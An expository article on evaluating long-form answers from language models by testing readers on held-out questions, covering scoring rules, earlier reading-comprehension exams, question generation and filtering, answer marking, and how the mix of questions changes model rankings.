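# Scoring Long Answers by What Readers Can Predict After Reading Them

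## What is measured when a reader is tested after reading

Reader-based evaluation grades a text by testing someone who has just read it. An evaluator asks the reader questions that the text's author never saw, and grades the text higher when the reader answers them better. The method is old, but its use in grading long answers by language models is new.

Suppose a town official asks a language model for a report on the town's reservoir, and the model writes four pages on the dam, the streams that feed it, the water quality and how much of the water the town uses. A local engineer writes twenty questions about the reservoir without showing them to the model, such as which of the three streams supplies most of the water and how long the supply would last in a drought. A newcomer to the town reads the report, then answers the questions by giving a probability for each possible answer. If the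 newcomer does well, and better than before reading, the report has conveyed something true about the reservoir. If not, the report, even if it looks polished, has failed this reader on these questions.

### The parts and the score

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of such a test in notation that suits almost any version of it.

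| Symbol | Meaning | In the reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | the request | "Write a report on the town's reservoir" |
| $z$ | the text that answers the request | the four pages |
| $x$ | a held-out question, which the writer did not see | Which stream supplies most of the water? |
| $y$ | the answer to $x$ | the north stream |
| $f$ | the reader | the newcomer |

The writer is the model under evaluation. Given a request $q$, it draws a text $z$ from a distribution $\pi(z \mid q)$, so the same request can produce different texts. The reader is a function $f$ that takes a question $x$ and a text $z$ and returns a forecast $f(x,z)$, a list of probabilities over the possible answers. If the possible answers are three streams, the newcomer's forecast might be [0.7, 0.2, 0.1]. The reader can be a person, such as a hydrologist or a schoolchild, or a language model standing in for one.

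Band and colleagues also assume that, given the question, the answer depends on neither the request nor the text. The question therefore has to be complete in itself. "How deep is it?" fails because the answer changes with the subject of the request. The assumption also requires that writing about the reservoir does not change it.

A scoring rule $S$ then turns the forecast and the true answer into a number. Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities earn the best expected score. The newcomer would get $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$ if the first stream is the right answer and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ if the third is. The quantity that the evaluator wants is the average of such scores:

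$$V(\pi, f, p) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,x,y)\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,S(f(x,z),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of requests, questions and answers. In practice the evaluator estimates $V$ from a sample of requests and a bank of questions for each. Part of $V$ reflects what the reader already knew. The evaluator can measure that part by testing the reader without the text, and then subtract it.

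$V$ depends on a text (or the writer that produces such texts), a reader and a question distribution, and a score is meaningless unless all three are specified. Changing only the reader can change how the texts rank. In *EXAM*, Sander and Dietz (2021) used a question-answering program as the reader of articles on school topics. They point out that a college textbook could score below a plainer machine-made article, because a textbook requires inferences that the program has trouble drawing. With a student as the reader, the textbook might well score higher.

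The conditions of reading, such as whether readers can look back at the text, are also part of $f$. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave engineers Russian technical passages in human and machine translation, with 41 multiple-choice questions. Engineers who answered from memory averaged 32.7 correct after the human translations and 28.4 after the machine ones, a statistically significant gap. When other engineers answered the same questions and could look back at the same passages, the averages were 34.1 and 32.2, and the gap was not significant.

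### How this differs from other ways of grading long texts

The simplest automatic alternative is to compare words. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so it works badly when two good texts use different words. Sander and Dietz ranked systems that assemble articles by their exam, by ROUGE against textbook chapters, and by three official measures based on human judgments of relevance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the exam's ranking correlated with the official ones at 0.74 to 0.75. ROUGE's ranking correlated with them at −0.07 to −0.01, which is almost no correlation. The textbook chapters contained the right information, but the systems had built their articles from Wikipedia paragraphs, and ROUGE mostly measured the difference in style. A test of the reader's knowledge is not sensitive to wording, which is a drawback when the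 wording itself matters, as in a legal notice.

A judge, human or model, reads the text and gives an opinion of it, which can cover qualities that no exam question tests, such as order, tone, repetition and whether the text follows the request. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a shared task that grades reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

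Two 2026 papers instead measure how well model judges reproduce human opinion. In *LFQA-E*, by Fan, Ling and colleagues, annotators with a reference answer to hand picked the better of two long answers or declared a tie. A second group of annotators with doctorates agreed with those verdicts 79.9% of the time on average. The best model judge in the main comparison, o1-mini, agreed 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for ROUGE and 47.7% for always preferring the longer answer. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a large collection of human preferences between long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people about 69% of the time and a plain logistic regression about 68%. Newer models have overtaken all of these judges, so the figures probably understate what a judge can do now.

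Even a judge that matched people perfectly would only predict what people prefer. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) collected experts' reasons for preferring one answer to another and compared them with the reasons crowdworkers gave in an earlier study. The experts focused more on factuality and completeness, while the crowdworkers focused more on conciseness and specific detail. Experts in the same field often disagreed because they valued different properties.

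Pfafflin's engineers learned more from machine translations than their opinions of them would suggest. Only 10% of their opinions rated the machine translations adequate in themselves, against 87% for the human ones. Engineers who had read no translation averaged 14.6 correct answers. Reading the machine translations added 13.8 correct answers and reading the human ones added 18.1, so the machine translations produced about three quarters of the improvement. The low ratings still had a basis, because the machine translations took longer to read (4.6 minutes a passage against 3.7) and the engineers complained of having to reread, extra effort that an untimed exam doesn't measure.

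Claim-by-claim fact checking is closest in spirit to the reader test, since both are about truth. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes two such methods: SAFE checks the separate claims of a long answer through search, and VeriScore takes the verifiable claim as its unit. Suppose the reservoir report wrongly states that the dam burst in 1931. If none of the engineer's twenty questions concerns the dam's history, the error won't affect the newcomer's score, and the newcomer will still believe the dam burst. A claim checker would catch the error, but it would also pass sixty true sentences about the men who built the dam, which would teach the newcomer nothing about the water. *GEIS* (2026) adds that measures of factual precision do not cover a long article's layout or hierarchy. The reader test detects those faults only when they stop a reader from finding the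 answer.

Testing readers also makes hedged claims easier to score. A checker that sorts claims into true and false has trouble with "Probably the north stream, about 60%," but a reader can use the 60% directly as a forecast, and scores over many questions show whether such hedges were warranted. This was the main reason Band and colleagues graded readers' forecasts instead of the text, since a confident error in a clinical note, for example, leads a doctor to a worse decision than an honest statement of doubt does.

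Testing readers is a weak way to detect padding. Sander and Dietz call their exam recall-oriented, meaning that an article earns credit for the answers it supplies and loses none for irrelevant material around them. They suggest limiting the article's length. A human reader's deadline also limits length to some extent, but there is no such limit when the reader is a program that can search any number of pages.

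### Three kinds of question

Some held-out questions ask for a fact that the text ought to state, such as the reservoir's capacity. The reader only has to find and understand it.

Other questions have answers that the text should support but doesn't state. Say the report gives 12 million cubic metres of usable water, daily consumption of 40,000 cubic metres and a dry-season inflow of 10,000 a day, but never says how many days the supply would last. To answer the drought question, the reader has to work out that the reservoir loses 30,000 cubic metres a day, then divide to get 400 days. The reader may fail because a figure is wrong or missing, or because the three figures are too scattered to connect. The reader may also be unable to do the sum, which is hardly the writer's fault.

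Orr and Small (1967), in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, sorted their exam questions into those that the text answered directly, those that it answered in other words, and those that required an inference. Accuracy fell from the first group to the second and again to the third in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering. The kind of question also affected which differences between texts the exam could detect. Three of the six comparisons on direct and paraphrased questions showed a significant difference between human translations and machine translations corrected by an editor, while none of the comparisons on inference questions did.

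The last kind of question concerns events that have not happened yet, such as whether the council will restrict garden watering before the end of next summer. The answer can't have leaked to the writer because it doesn't exist yet. The evaluator collects the reader's forecast now and scores it after the summer ends. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was sensible, so the evaluator needs many such questions.

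The notation of Band and colleagues allows questions about future events, because the user meets the question at some later point and the truth is a probability distribution over answers, unknown to the user. Their training questions, though, came from existing question-answering datasets, where the answers were already settled. Future events can violate the assumption that the text does not affect the answer. If the council reads the reservoir report and restricts watering because of it, the report has helped make its forecast come true. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing events that the report's audience does not control, or by keeping the report from that audience until the event resolves.

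### Earlier exams

Schools were the first to test readers after reading. Burgess (1921), in *The Measurement of Silent Reading*, described the teacher's problem as "How much did the child get out of what he read?" The most common test at the time had children read a story and retell it. Critics objected that retelling measured skill in composition as well as reading, and some test makers added questions. Monroe (1922), in *A Critical Study of Certain Silent Reading Tests*, warned that questions had a similar fault if pupils answered from memory, because the score might then reflect memory and not reading. One test that Monroe studied avoided this problem by printing the passage again beside the questions.

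All of these tests kept the passage the same and measured the pupil. To grade a text, the evaluator has to vary the text and hold the readers constant or assign them at random. W. L. Taylor did this in 1953 with the cloze procedure, which removes words from a passage at random and counts how many of the blanks readers can fill. The more they fill, the more readable the passage. In a note on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", Matuschak quotes Taylor's contrast with ordinary sentence-completion tests, where the examiner picks the missing words to test particular knowledge. Random deletion removes the examiner's choice of words, but also their control over what the test covers. Readers can also often restore a missing word from its neighbours without following the argument.

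To evaluate machine translation, Orr and Small tested 384 graduate students at about thirty American universities on complete journal articles. Each student read a human translation, a corrected machine translation and a raw machine translation, each of a different article. The order rotated between groups so that practice and fatigue would not favour one version. Physics students answered 83.6% of the questions correctly with human translations, 81.0% with corrected machine translations and 75.6% with raw ones. The gap was larger when time was counted, as they gave 29% fewer correct answers per ten minutes with raw machine translations than with human ones.

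Researchers on automatic summaries later took up the method. *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance* (Morris, Kasper and Adams, 1992) found no difference in comprehension between readers of machine-made extracts and readers of the full document. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1998 US government evaluation in which the summarising systems received topics and documents but not the questions. The questions were therefore held out in this report's sense, but no reader was tested. Instead, assessors compared each summary with an answer key and marked which answers it contained. The longest summaries, at 35–40% of the original's length, scored highest.

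Human readers made this kind of test expensive and unreliable. Sander and Dietz recount that a proposal to test machine translations by having people read them and answer questions ended after 2002 because the people were inconsistent. In their own exam, a program answered the questions, since they reasoned that even an imperfect program would treat every system alike. The exam had 2,320 questions from middle-school textbooks, and once these had been collected, grading a new system needed no further human work.

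## Writing or generating the held-out questions

Sander and Dietz graded articles on school topics with questions from textbooks, but most subjects have no ready-made exam. The evaluator can ask experts to write one or have a model generate it from a source document or a reference answer. The evaluator can also start from existing questions and invent a request to fit each one. Some questions will be faulty wherever they come from, so every procedure needs filters. If the questions have no fixed options, a person or a program also has to mark the replies.

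### Experts write the questions

For *PROXYQA*, Tan and Guo (2024) had five experienced researchers write 100 requests for long reports on subjects including AI research, history, sport and agriculture. One request is for a report on how engineers came to split the training of large models across many processors. For each request, a researcher listed the points a satisfactory report would have to contain and wrote true-or-false statements about them. Other researchers then checked these statements and added their own until all agreed that the set covered the subject. The requests had an average of 15.5 statements each, or about 1,550 in all.

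The researchers kept the statements simple so that a wrong answer would indicate a gap in the report rather than a weak reader. When they relabelled 50 of the statements, their agreement was 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that the statements have clear answers, but not that they cover the right things.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the readers. Each received a report and one statement at a time, and had to reply "True", "False" or "Not mentioned" from the report alone. "Not mentioned" matters because without it, a reader could get about half the answers right by guessing, even if the report were blank. Five experts checked 100 of GPT-4's replies and counted a reply as wrong if GPT-4 had missed something in the report or had used its own knowledge. They accepted 91%.

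Tan and Guo also compared the exam with human rankings. Five postgraduates ranked reports by four models on ten of the requests, a small sample. They preferred New Bing, a chatbot with web search, to GPT-4 Turbo. The exam also scored New Bing higher, while GPT judges favored GPT-4 Turbo. On reports from these two systems, the exam matched an individual postgraduate's preference 66% of the time, compared with 44% to 45% for the GPT judges. The postgraduates matched each other only 52% of the time. The exam's higher figure isn't surprising, since any method that consistently matches the majority's preference will agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other.

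The longest reports scored among the lowest. LLaMA2-13B, a 2023 model with no training in following instructions, averaged 1,907 words and 4% correct, while New Bing averaged 1,168 words and 39%. Length alone is clearly not enough for a high score, but longer reports mostly scored higher among the other systems, so these figures don't rule out an advantage for length.

This procedure mainly requires experts' time, and requires it repeatedly. About half of the requests concern subjects on which the right answer changes, so Tan and Guo planned to keep adding and revising statements. The procedure's typical flaw is that the exam reflects what its writers happen to consider important. Every model scored lower on the full set of statements than on those from a single expert, presumably because each additional expert asked about points the reports had left out.

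### A model generates them from a source document

When the writer's task is to condense a document, the questions can come from that document. *Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test automatically designed posters of scientific papers. For each of 100 papers, OpenAI's model o3 wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, half of them "verbatim" questions on facts that the paper states and half "interpretive" questions on its broader meaning. Six models that can read images then answered the questions from a picture of the poster alone. Posters drawn by GPT-4o looked attractive at first glance, but much of their text was garbled, and the models scored badly when answering from them.

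A quiz like this favours posters with more text, so Pang and colleagues adjust the percentage of correct answers, $s_r$, for length:

$$s_a = s_r\left(1 + \frac{1}{\max(1,\, L/W)}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the poster's text and $W$ is the median length of human-designed posters. A poster's score is doubled if its length is at most $W$, and multiplied by 1.5 if its length is $2W$. A poster of length $W$ with 60% correct therefore scores 120, the same as one of length $2W$ with 80% correct. The data do not determine this trade-off between length and accuracy, so it makes sense to report $s_r$ as well.

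The procedure produced 10,000 questions, over six times as many as Tan and Guo's researchers wrote, for only the price of the model calls. Other work on posters has adopted it, including *EfficientPosterGen* (2026), which uses three model readers. *From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control* (2026) had 30 papers with no quiz, so it generated 100 questions for each paper once and froze them before comparing any systems. Freezing ensures that every system gets the same questions and that no one can adjust them after seeing the posters.

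The usual problem with having a model generate the questions is that they may cover anything in the document, whether or not a reader would want to know it. The papers in the study by Pang and colleagues averaged 12,156 words and their authors' posters averaged 774, about 6% as many, so even an excellent poster has to leave out the answers to many verbatim questions. The answer key also repeats any mistake in the document.

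*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a shared task in which models wrote quizzes on textbooks, lectures and fact-checks. Some of their questions asked for the document's author or title instead of asking about its subject. For their own baseline, the organisers took passages at regular intervals through each text and asked a model for one question on each, which stops the questions from clustering around the opening pages.

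### A model generates them from a reference answer

A report that draws on many sources has no single document behind it, but the evaluator may have a reference text, meaning a good answer to the same request, usually by a person. The exam then tests how much of the reference's content the new text conveys. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, built such an exam for summaries and called it QAEval. It has four steps:

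1. A program picks out the noun phrases in the reference summary, each of which will be the answer to a question.
2. A language model takes the sentence around each phrase and writes a question that the phrase answers.
3. Another model, the reader, searches the summary under test and returns either a piece of its text or nothing.
4. A program compares the reader's reply with the original phrase, and the score is the average over all questions.

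When the program picked noun phrases as answers, the questions covered 91% of the facts that human annotators had marked in the references, compared with 57% when it picked only names. The questions still missed details inside noun phrases. For example, from the sentence "A Turkish novelist was arrested", the model generates the question "Who was arrested?", so no question tests the novelist's nationality.

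The model's questions were wordier than an expert's. An expert wrote "Who filed a lawsuit seeking a new election?", while the model put the dates of the lawsuit and the planned inauguration before the same question. Surprisingly, the model's questions ranked summarising systems slightly better. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the extra words helped the reader find the right sentence by matching keywords. If so, the advantage would come from how that reader works, not from better questions.

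Two steps limited the exam's accuracy. First, the reader had trouble telling whether a summary contained an answer at all. Its F1 score on this task (a measure that combines missed answers and false alarms) was 92 out of 100 on a standard set of questions about Wikipedia, but only 52 on one collection of summaries. Second, the marking program often rejected correct replies that used different words. When people did both jobs for a small sample from that collection, the correlation between the exam's scores and human ratings of single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and a second collection showed no such gain.

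Errors of this kind partly cancel out over many questions. QAEval ranked whole systems more accurately than ROUGE did, using over 5,000 questions per system, but it ranked single summaries slightly less accurately, using about 110 questions per summary. Today's models read and mark much better, but grading a single report will always be harder than ranking the models that write reports.

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CRUX, in which a model generates a request and 10 or 15 questions from a human-written summary of several news articles. The model then rates from 0 to 5 how well a given text answers each question, without answering the questions itself. A question counts as answerable if its rating is 3 or more, and the text's coverage is the share of questions that are answerable.

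Measuring coverage on both the passages that a search system finds for the writer and the finished report shows where information is lost. In one collection, reports written without any search covered 27% of the questions, and those written with the best search system covered 45%. When Ju and colleagues supplied passages that together answered every question, the reports still covered only 65%, so the writer had left out about a third of the answers. The human summary covered 95%, but the questions came from that summary, so its score serves only as an upper limit.

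As a check, three people judged 30 of the reports. Their coverage figures correlated with the model's at 0.8 or more, although the three people agreed with each other only moderately. On single passages, the model identified 40% of the cases that people considered answerable, so its coverage figures may be too low.

Answerability is also weaker evidence than a correct answer. Suppose a report gives the reservoir's capacity as 21 million cubic metres when the true figure is 12 million. The question about capacity counts as answerable, so the report gets credit, even though a reader who relied on it would answer incorrectly. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is limited in assessing factual correctness.

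This procedure needs a good reference text for every request, and obtaining one often takes more resources than any other step. The computing can also be substantial. CRUX took about 14 days on four graphics processors, though that included rewriting articles into some 500,000 passages.

Questions drawn from a reference give a report no credit for something true and important that the reference lacks. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written surveys of research fields with questions drawn from paragraphs of human-written surveys. The AI-written surveys did markedly worse than human-written ones, but some of that gap could come from the questions, because human surveyors may tend to emphasize the same things as the surveys that supplied the questions. Using several references helps. QAEval's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries rose by about half when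 it used four references instead of one.

### An existing question set supplies them

Band and colleagues instead start with a question and its answer from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, and have a language model turn the question into an open-ended request of the form "Write a paragraph about …". For example, "Which stream supplies most of the reservoir's water?" might become "Write a paragraph about the streams that feed the reservoir." The writer sees only the request, and the reader later answers the original question.

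The conversion takes one model call per question, and the answer key already exists. It also works in any field that has a question set. Band and colleagues applied it to quiz-show questions, school-level science questions and biomedical questions written by experts.

The weakness of this method is that each text is tested with only one question, and the request for the text was written to fit that question. Over thousands of paragraphs, this is enough to show whether a writer's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which was the purpose here, but it is a poor measure of any one report. Turning a question into a request is also hard to do well. If the request is too close to the question, the question is no longer really held out, and if it is too broad, a good text may have no reason to mention the answer. The writer may also have been trained on public question sets.

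### Filtering the questions

Suppose a model has to write a question from this sentence in a water survey: "In the dry summer of 2022, the north stream supplied 62% of the water entering Alder Reservoir, the west stream 27% and the mill stream 11%." Its first attempt is:

> According to the survey, which stream was the main source? (a) the north stream, with well over half of the water; (b) the west stream; (c) the mill stream.

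The evaluator should reject this. A reader who has only the writer's report doesn't know which survey, reservoir or year the question means, and option (a) gives the answer away. A better version is:

> Which stream supplied the most water to Alder Reservoir in the summer of 2022? (a) the north stream; (b) the west stream; (c) the mill stream.

Questions often lack necessary context, so some question-writing prompts forbid this. The prompt in *Super Research* (2026) requires names and dates in the question, and the checking prompt in *KnowledgeGain* (2026) rejects "Which chemical showed the strongest reported association?" because "reported" implies a particular study. Every pipeline also needs five filters.

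**The source answers the question.** A second model or a person tries to answer from the source, and the evaluator drops the question if they can't. This removes questions whose answers the generator invented, but it can also remove good ones. In an example from Ju and colleagues, a model wrote ten questions from a news summary about a student who turned a graduation speech into a group dance. The filter checked the questions against passages that a model had rewritten from the original articles, and it dropped two because it didn't find their answers there. The summary answers both questions, which were how many students took part (more than 230) and whether the student had ever had dance lessons (no).

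**The question has only one correct answer.** The accepted question has to include the year because the west stream might supply more in a wet summer. "How has the reservoir changed?" would fail because many different replies could be right.

**The wording alone shouldn't reveal the answer.** To check this, the evaluator gives the question and its options to several models without the source. If they do much better than chance, either the wording reveals the answer or the models learned it in training. The wording is the more likely cause when the questions are about something obscure, such as a little-known reservoir. The order of the options can also be a clue if the right one tends to come first, so *Any2Poster* (2026), which quizzes model readers on posters, shuffles the options before each reading.

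**The question doesn't duplicate another.** "What share of Alder Reservoir's water came from the north stream in the summer of 2022?" tests nearly the same fact as the accepted question, so keeping both in the exam would count that fact twice. A reader who sees both at once may also infer one answer from the other. Tan and Guo showed their readers one statement at a time, which prevents this.

**The answer key is right.** Someone answers the question from the source without seeing the key, and a person settles any disagreement. Models can write a good question and still get its answer wrong. Šindelář and Bojar report that the systems in their task generally supplied very poor reference answers, even when the questions were acceptable. Sun and colleagues check their keys automatically, for instance by requiring at least two substantial sentences, concrete details and words in common with the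 source paragraph, but a key with the wrong number could meet all three requirements.

General measures of question quality cannot replace these checks. Šindelář and Bojar scored whole quizzes by how similar the questions were to different parts of the text, and all four question-writing systems scored almost the same. But one system had written many questions about a completely different part of the material, which an answerability test would have caught.

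### Marking free-text answers

Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are preferable partly because marking them only requires comparing the answers with a key. But the options help the reader, since someone who couldn't have named the north stream may still recognise it in a list.

The simplest way to mark free-text answers is with a program that looks for the same words as in the answer key. Deutsch and colleagues tested this on questions where the summary contained an answer and the reader gave one. A person judged 84% of the replies correct, but only 30.5% matched the key exactly. Giving partial credit for shared words raised the average score to only 47%. For one question, the key was "The February assassination" and the reader replied "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both describe the same event, but the program gave the reply little or no credit. We should expect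 such mismatches when the key comes from one text and the reply from another.

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also mark too generously. In the shared task that Šindelář and Bojar ran, markers saw the source text, the question and the reply, but no answer key. One question asked which of three politicians' statements a fact-check was about, and whether that statement was true. The right reply was "TRUE, SECTION C". Gemma-3-27b, the best of the submitted markers, gave both that reply and "FALSE, SECTION C" 100 out of 100. In another test, the source was about a political party's election committee and the question was about making insulin with bacteria. One model ignored the source and explained the process from general knowledge, and the marker gave it 95.

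The organisers also gave the markers deliberately scrambled or mismatched questions and answers. Gemma's average mark was 83 on ordinary pairs, and 33, 59 and 67 in three of these tests, where nearly all the marks should have been close to zero. The average for a smaller model, Mistral-7b, fell only from 62 to between 55 and 59. A few replies deserved high marks because they correctly stated that the text didn't answer the question, but Šindelář and Bojar doubt that this explains much of the result. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better. The test is easy enough to repeat on any marker before relying on it.

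Giving the marker an answer key makes its job easier, since it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Sun and colleagues do this for the questions they generate from human surveys. Their reader must also cite the passages that support its answer. An answer that sounds plausible still scores zero if the marker finds those passages insufficient, as the insulin answer would have.

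They also apply a set of general questions to every survey. Some of these are about the survey itself rather than its subject, such as whether it makes clear predictions about future research. The general questions have no answer key, so the grading model has to judge the quality of each answer, which is the kind of judgment the exam was supposed to replace.

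## How the choice of questions decides the ranking

The questions in an exam are a sample of all the questions that readers of the text will face. A sample with too many questions of one kind favours texts that are strong on that kind, so the less useful text can rank first.

Say two models each write a report on the town's reservoir. Report A is full of measurements, while report B explains why the water level rises and falls. People who read A answer 80% of numerical questions and 40% of causal questions correctly. People who read B answer 50% and 70%. If a share $n$ of the questions is numerical, the scores are:

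$$V_A = 0.8n + 0.4(1-n), \qquad V_B = 0.5n + 0.7(1-n)$$

| Share of numerical questions | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The reports and their readers are the same in every row. Adding more questions in the same proportions wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise score for the wrong mixture. If one report were better on both kinds of question, it would win at any value of $n$, so changing the mixture can reverse a ranking only when each report is better on a different kind.

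*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) gave the items in existing benchmarks 100,000 random sets of weights to test how often the ranking of models changed. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, about half of the weightings reversed the order of the top two models, as one would expect if they were nearly tied. On a set of news summaries, fewer than 0.01% did.

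Real questions can differ from generated ones much more than a random reweighting of the generated ones would. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from a Polish university faculty's documents with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words ("Session end date?"), and the generated ones 15.7. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones.

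Kucia and Gawlik used both sets to choose a search system for a chatbot. On the generated questions, a hybrid system that combined keyword matching with search by meaning found the right page in its top five results 89.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for search by meaning alone. On the students' questions, the hybrid system scored 52.7% and search by meaning scored 54.5%, a difference of only three questions out of 165. Anyone choosing by the generated questions would therefore have picked the hybrid system, which took 1.7 times as long and gave students no benefit.

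van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, made a similar comparison on four document collections, with about 100 generated and 100 human questions for each. The two sets mostly agreed on how to rank search settings. When the systems differed in the model that wrote the answers, the rankings often disagreed, and some were reversed. Only four or five models were in each ranking, so chance could explain some of this, but comparing writers is exactly what reader-based evaluation is for.

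### Where the skew comes from

Question generators tend to produce questions about names, numbers and other single facts. Early programs were designed to do this. *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017) describes finding the people, places and times in a passage and inserting them into question templates. Language models can produce questions about anything, but Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues found in *Know Your RAG* (2024) that 95% of the questions from a widely available prompt asked for a single fact. The true share may be a little lower, since the model that sorted the questions overused that category. An exam like this would have $n$ close to 1, and report A would win easily.

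Human question writers also tend to ask about one paragraph at a time. In *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025), a single paragraph was enough to answer 90% of the questions that people wrote about legal web pages, compared with 83% of the machine-generated questions. The people usually read one paragraph, wrote questions about it and moved on to the next.

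Questions written from a single reference text favour texts that resemble it. This may have disadvantaged the AI-written surveys in the test by Sun and colleagues. In *KnowledgeGain*, students read about research in an abstract, a news article or a tweet, then answered questions that a model had written from the abstract. The questions favoured the abstracts, but students learned about as much from the news articles. They learned much less from the tweets, though the questions may explain part of that gap.

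The wording of a question can also favour the reference, especially when the reader is a program that matches keywords. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, tested a keyword search program on questions about web pages. Its accuracy in finding the right page, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 when the questions used the page's vocabulary and 0.20 when they used different words.

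Drawing the questions from one of the competing texts is worse still. If every question comes from report A, its readers have seen all the answers, and report B gets credit only where the two overlap. Some methods draw questions from the text under test for a different purpose. *QFS-Composer* (2026) describes QAGS, which writes questions from a summary and answers them from the source document to check whether the summary is accurate. A related method, QuestEval, adds questions from the source and weights them by importance, so a summary also loses points for leaving out something important.

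Very easy questions don't distinguish between texts. If half of the exam's questions are so easy that readers of both reports answer them correctly regardless of what they read, the gap between the reports' scores halves, while the random error falls by only about 30%. Questions that nobody can answer have the same effect. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), about two thirds of the generated multiple-choice questions were unsuitable for a data science course, for reasons including trivial content, hints at the answer and wrong options that were easy to rule out.

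In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a model four-choice questions about long conversations. It got 81% right without seeing the conversations, but only 60% after they made the wrong options harder. That change also increased the accuracy gap from 13.3 to 18.5 percentage points between shortened conversations that contained the evidence for an answer and equally long ones that didn't.

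True-or-false questions reward guessing, which can change a ranking if only some of the questions have this format. Suppose that 40% of the reservoir questions are numerical and 60% are causal, and that the percentages given earlier are the percentages of answers that readers actually know. Without guessing, report B wins by 0.62 to 0.56. Now suppose that the causal questions are true-or-false, and that readers guess when they don't know the answer. Half of their guesses are right, so the causal scores rise from 0.40 to 0.70 for A and from 0.70 to 0.85 for B. B's lead on these questions falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and A wins overall by 0.74 to 0.71.

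*KnowledgeGain* includes an "I do not know" option but marks it as wrong, so a reader who wants a high score should still guess. Asking readers for forecasts and grading them with a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to guess.

### Known and hidden questions

The October 2026 study by Yao and colleagues is mainly about what happens when a text is prepared for one question and then used to answer others. Applications that make repeated calls to a language model carry text from one call to the next and shorten it to save money, which is called context compaction. When the application shortens the text, it has the current question but not the later ones.

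For their main experiment, Yao and colleagues used 300 short paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test with several questions on each paragraph. For nearly every question, annotators had already marked the sentences that contain the evidence. The first question on each paragraph was the known one, and the others were hidden, or held out. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna estimated how likely each sentence was to be needed for the known question, and the method kept the most likely ones until it reached 25% of the paragraph's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers compared these sentences with ones kept at random, up to the same length.

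In one paragraph about the poet Pushkin, for example, the known question was whether he was a published and recognised author. A version of the method that kept a quarter of the sentences chose the two about his early success and deleted those that answered a hidden question about what happened to him in 1820.

The same model then read each shortened text and judged whether each candidate answer was correct. With the full paragraphs, it was right about 89% of the time, while answering "no" to everything would have scored 55.6%. With a quarter of the tokens, its accuracy was:

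| What the reader received | Known question | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept at random | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Sentences chosen for the known question | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Words chosen without any question | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Summary written for the known question | 89.2% | 69.1% |
| Summary written for unknown later questions | 78.9% | 79.3% |

Choosing sentences for the known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points (95% interval 9.1 to 13.8). On hidden questions, the difference was −0.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), so the study detected no gain. The result was similar when Yao and colleagues picked a different known question at random, and when they used another model as the reader.

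The model gpt-6.1-sol wrote two kinds of summary. The kind written for a known question scored about ten points higher than the other on that question and about ten points lower on the hidden questions. An evaluator who tested only the known question would have chosen the summary that did worse on the hidden ones.

The average for hidden questions also concealed two opposite effects. About 35% of the hidden questions shared at least one sentence of evidence with the known question. On these, choosing sentences for the known question beat random deletion by 4.3 points. On the rest, which shared no evidence with it, the method lost by 2.9 points because it kept only 18% of their evidence, compared with the 25% expected from random deletion. If those figures held for other mixtures, the method would beat random deletion on average once more than about 40% of later questions shared evidence with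 the known one. The ranking therefore depends on the test's mixture of questions here too, although Yao and colleagues made this split after seeing the data.

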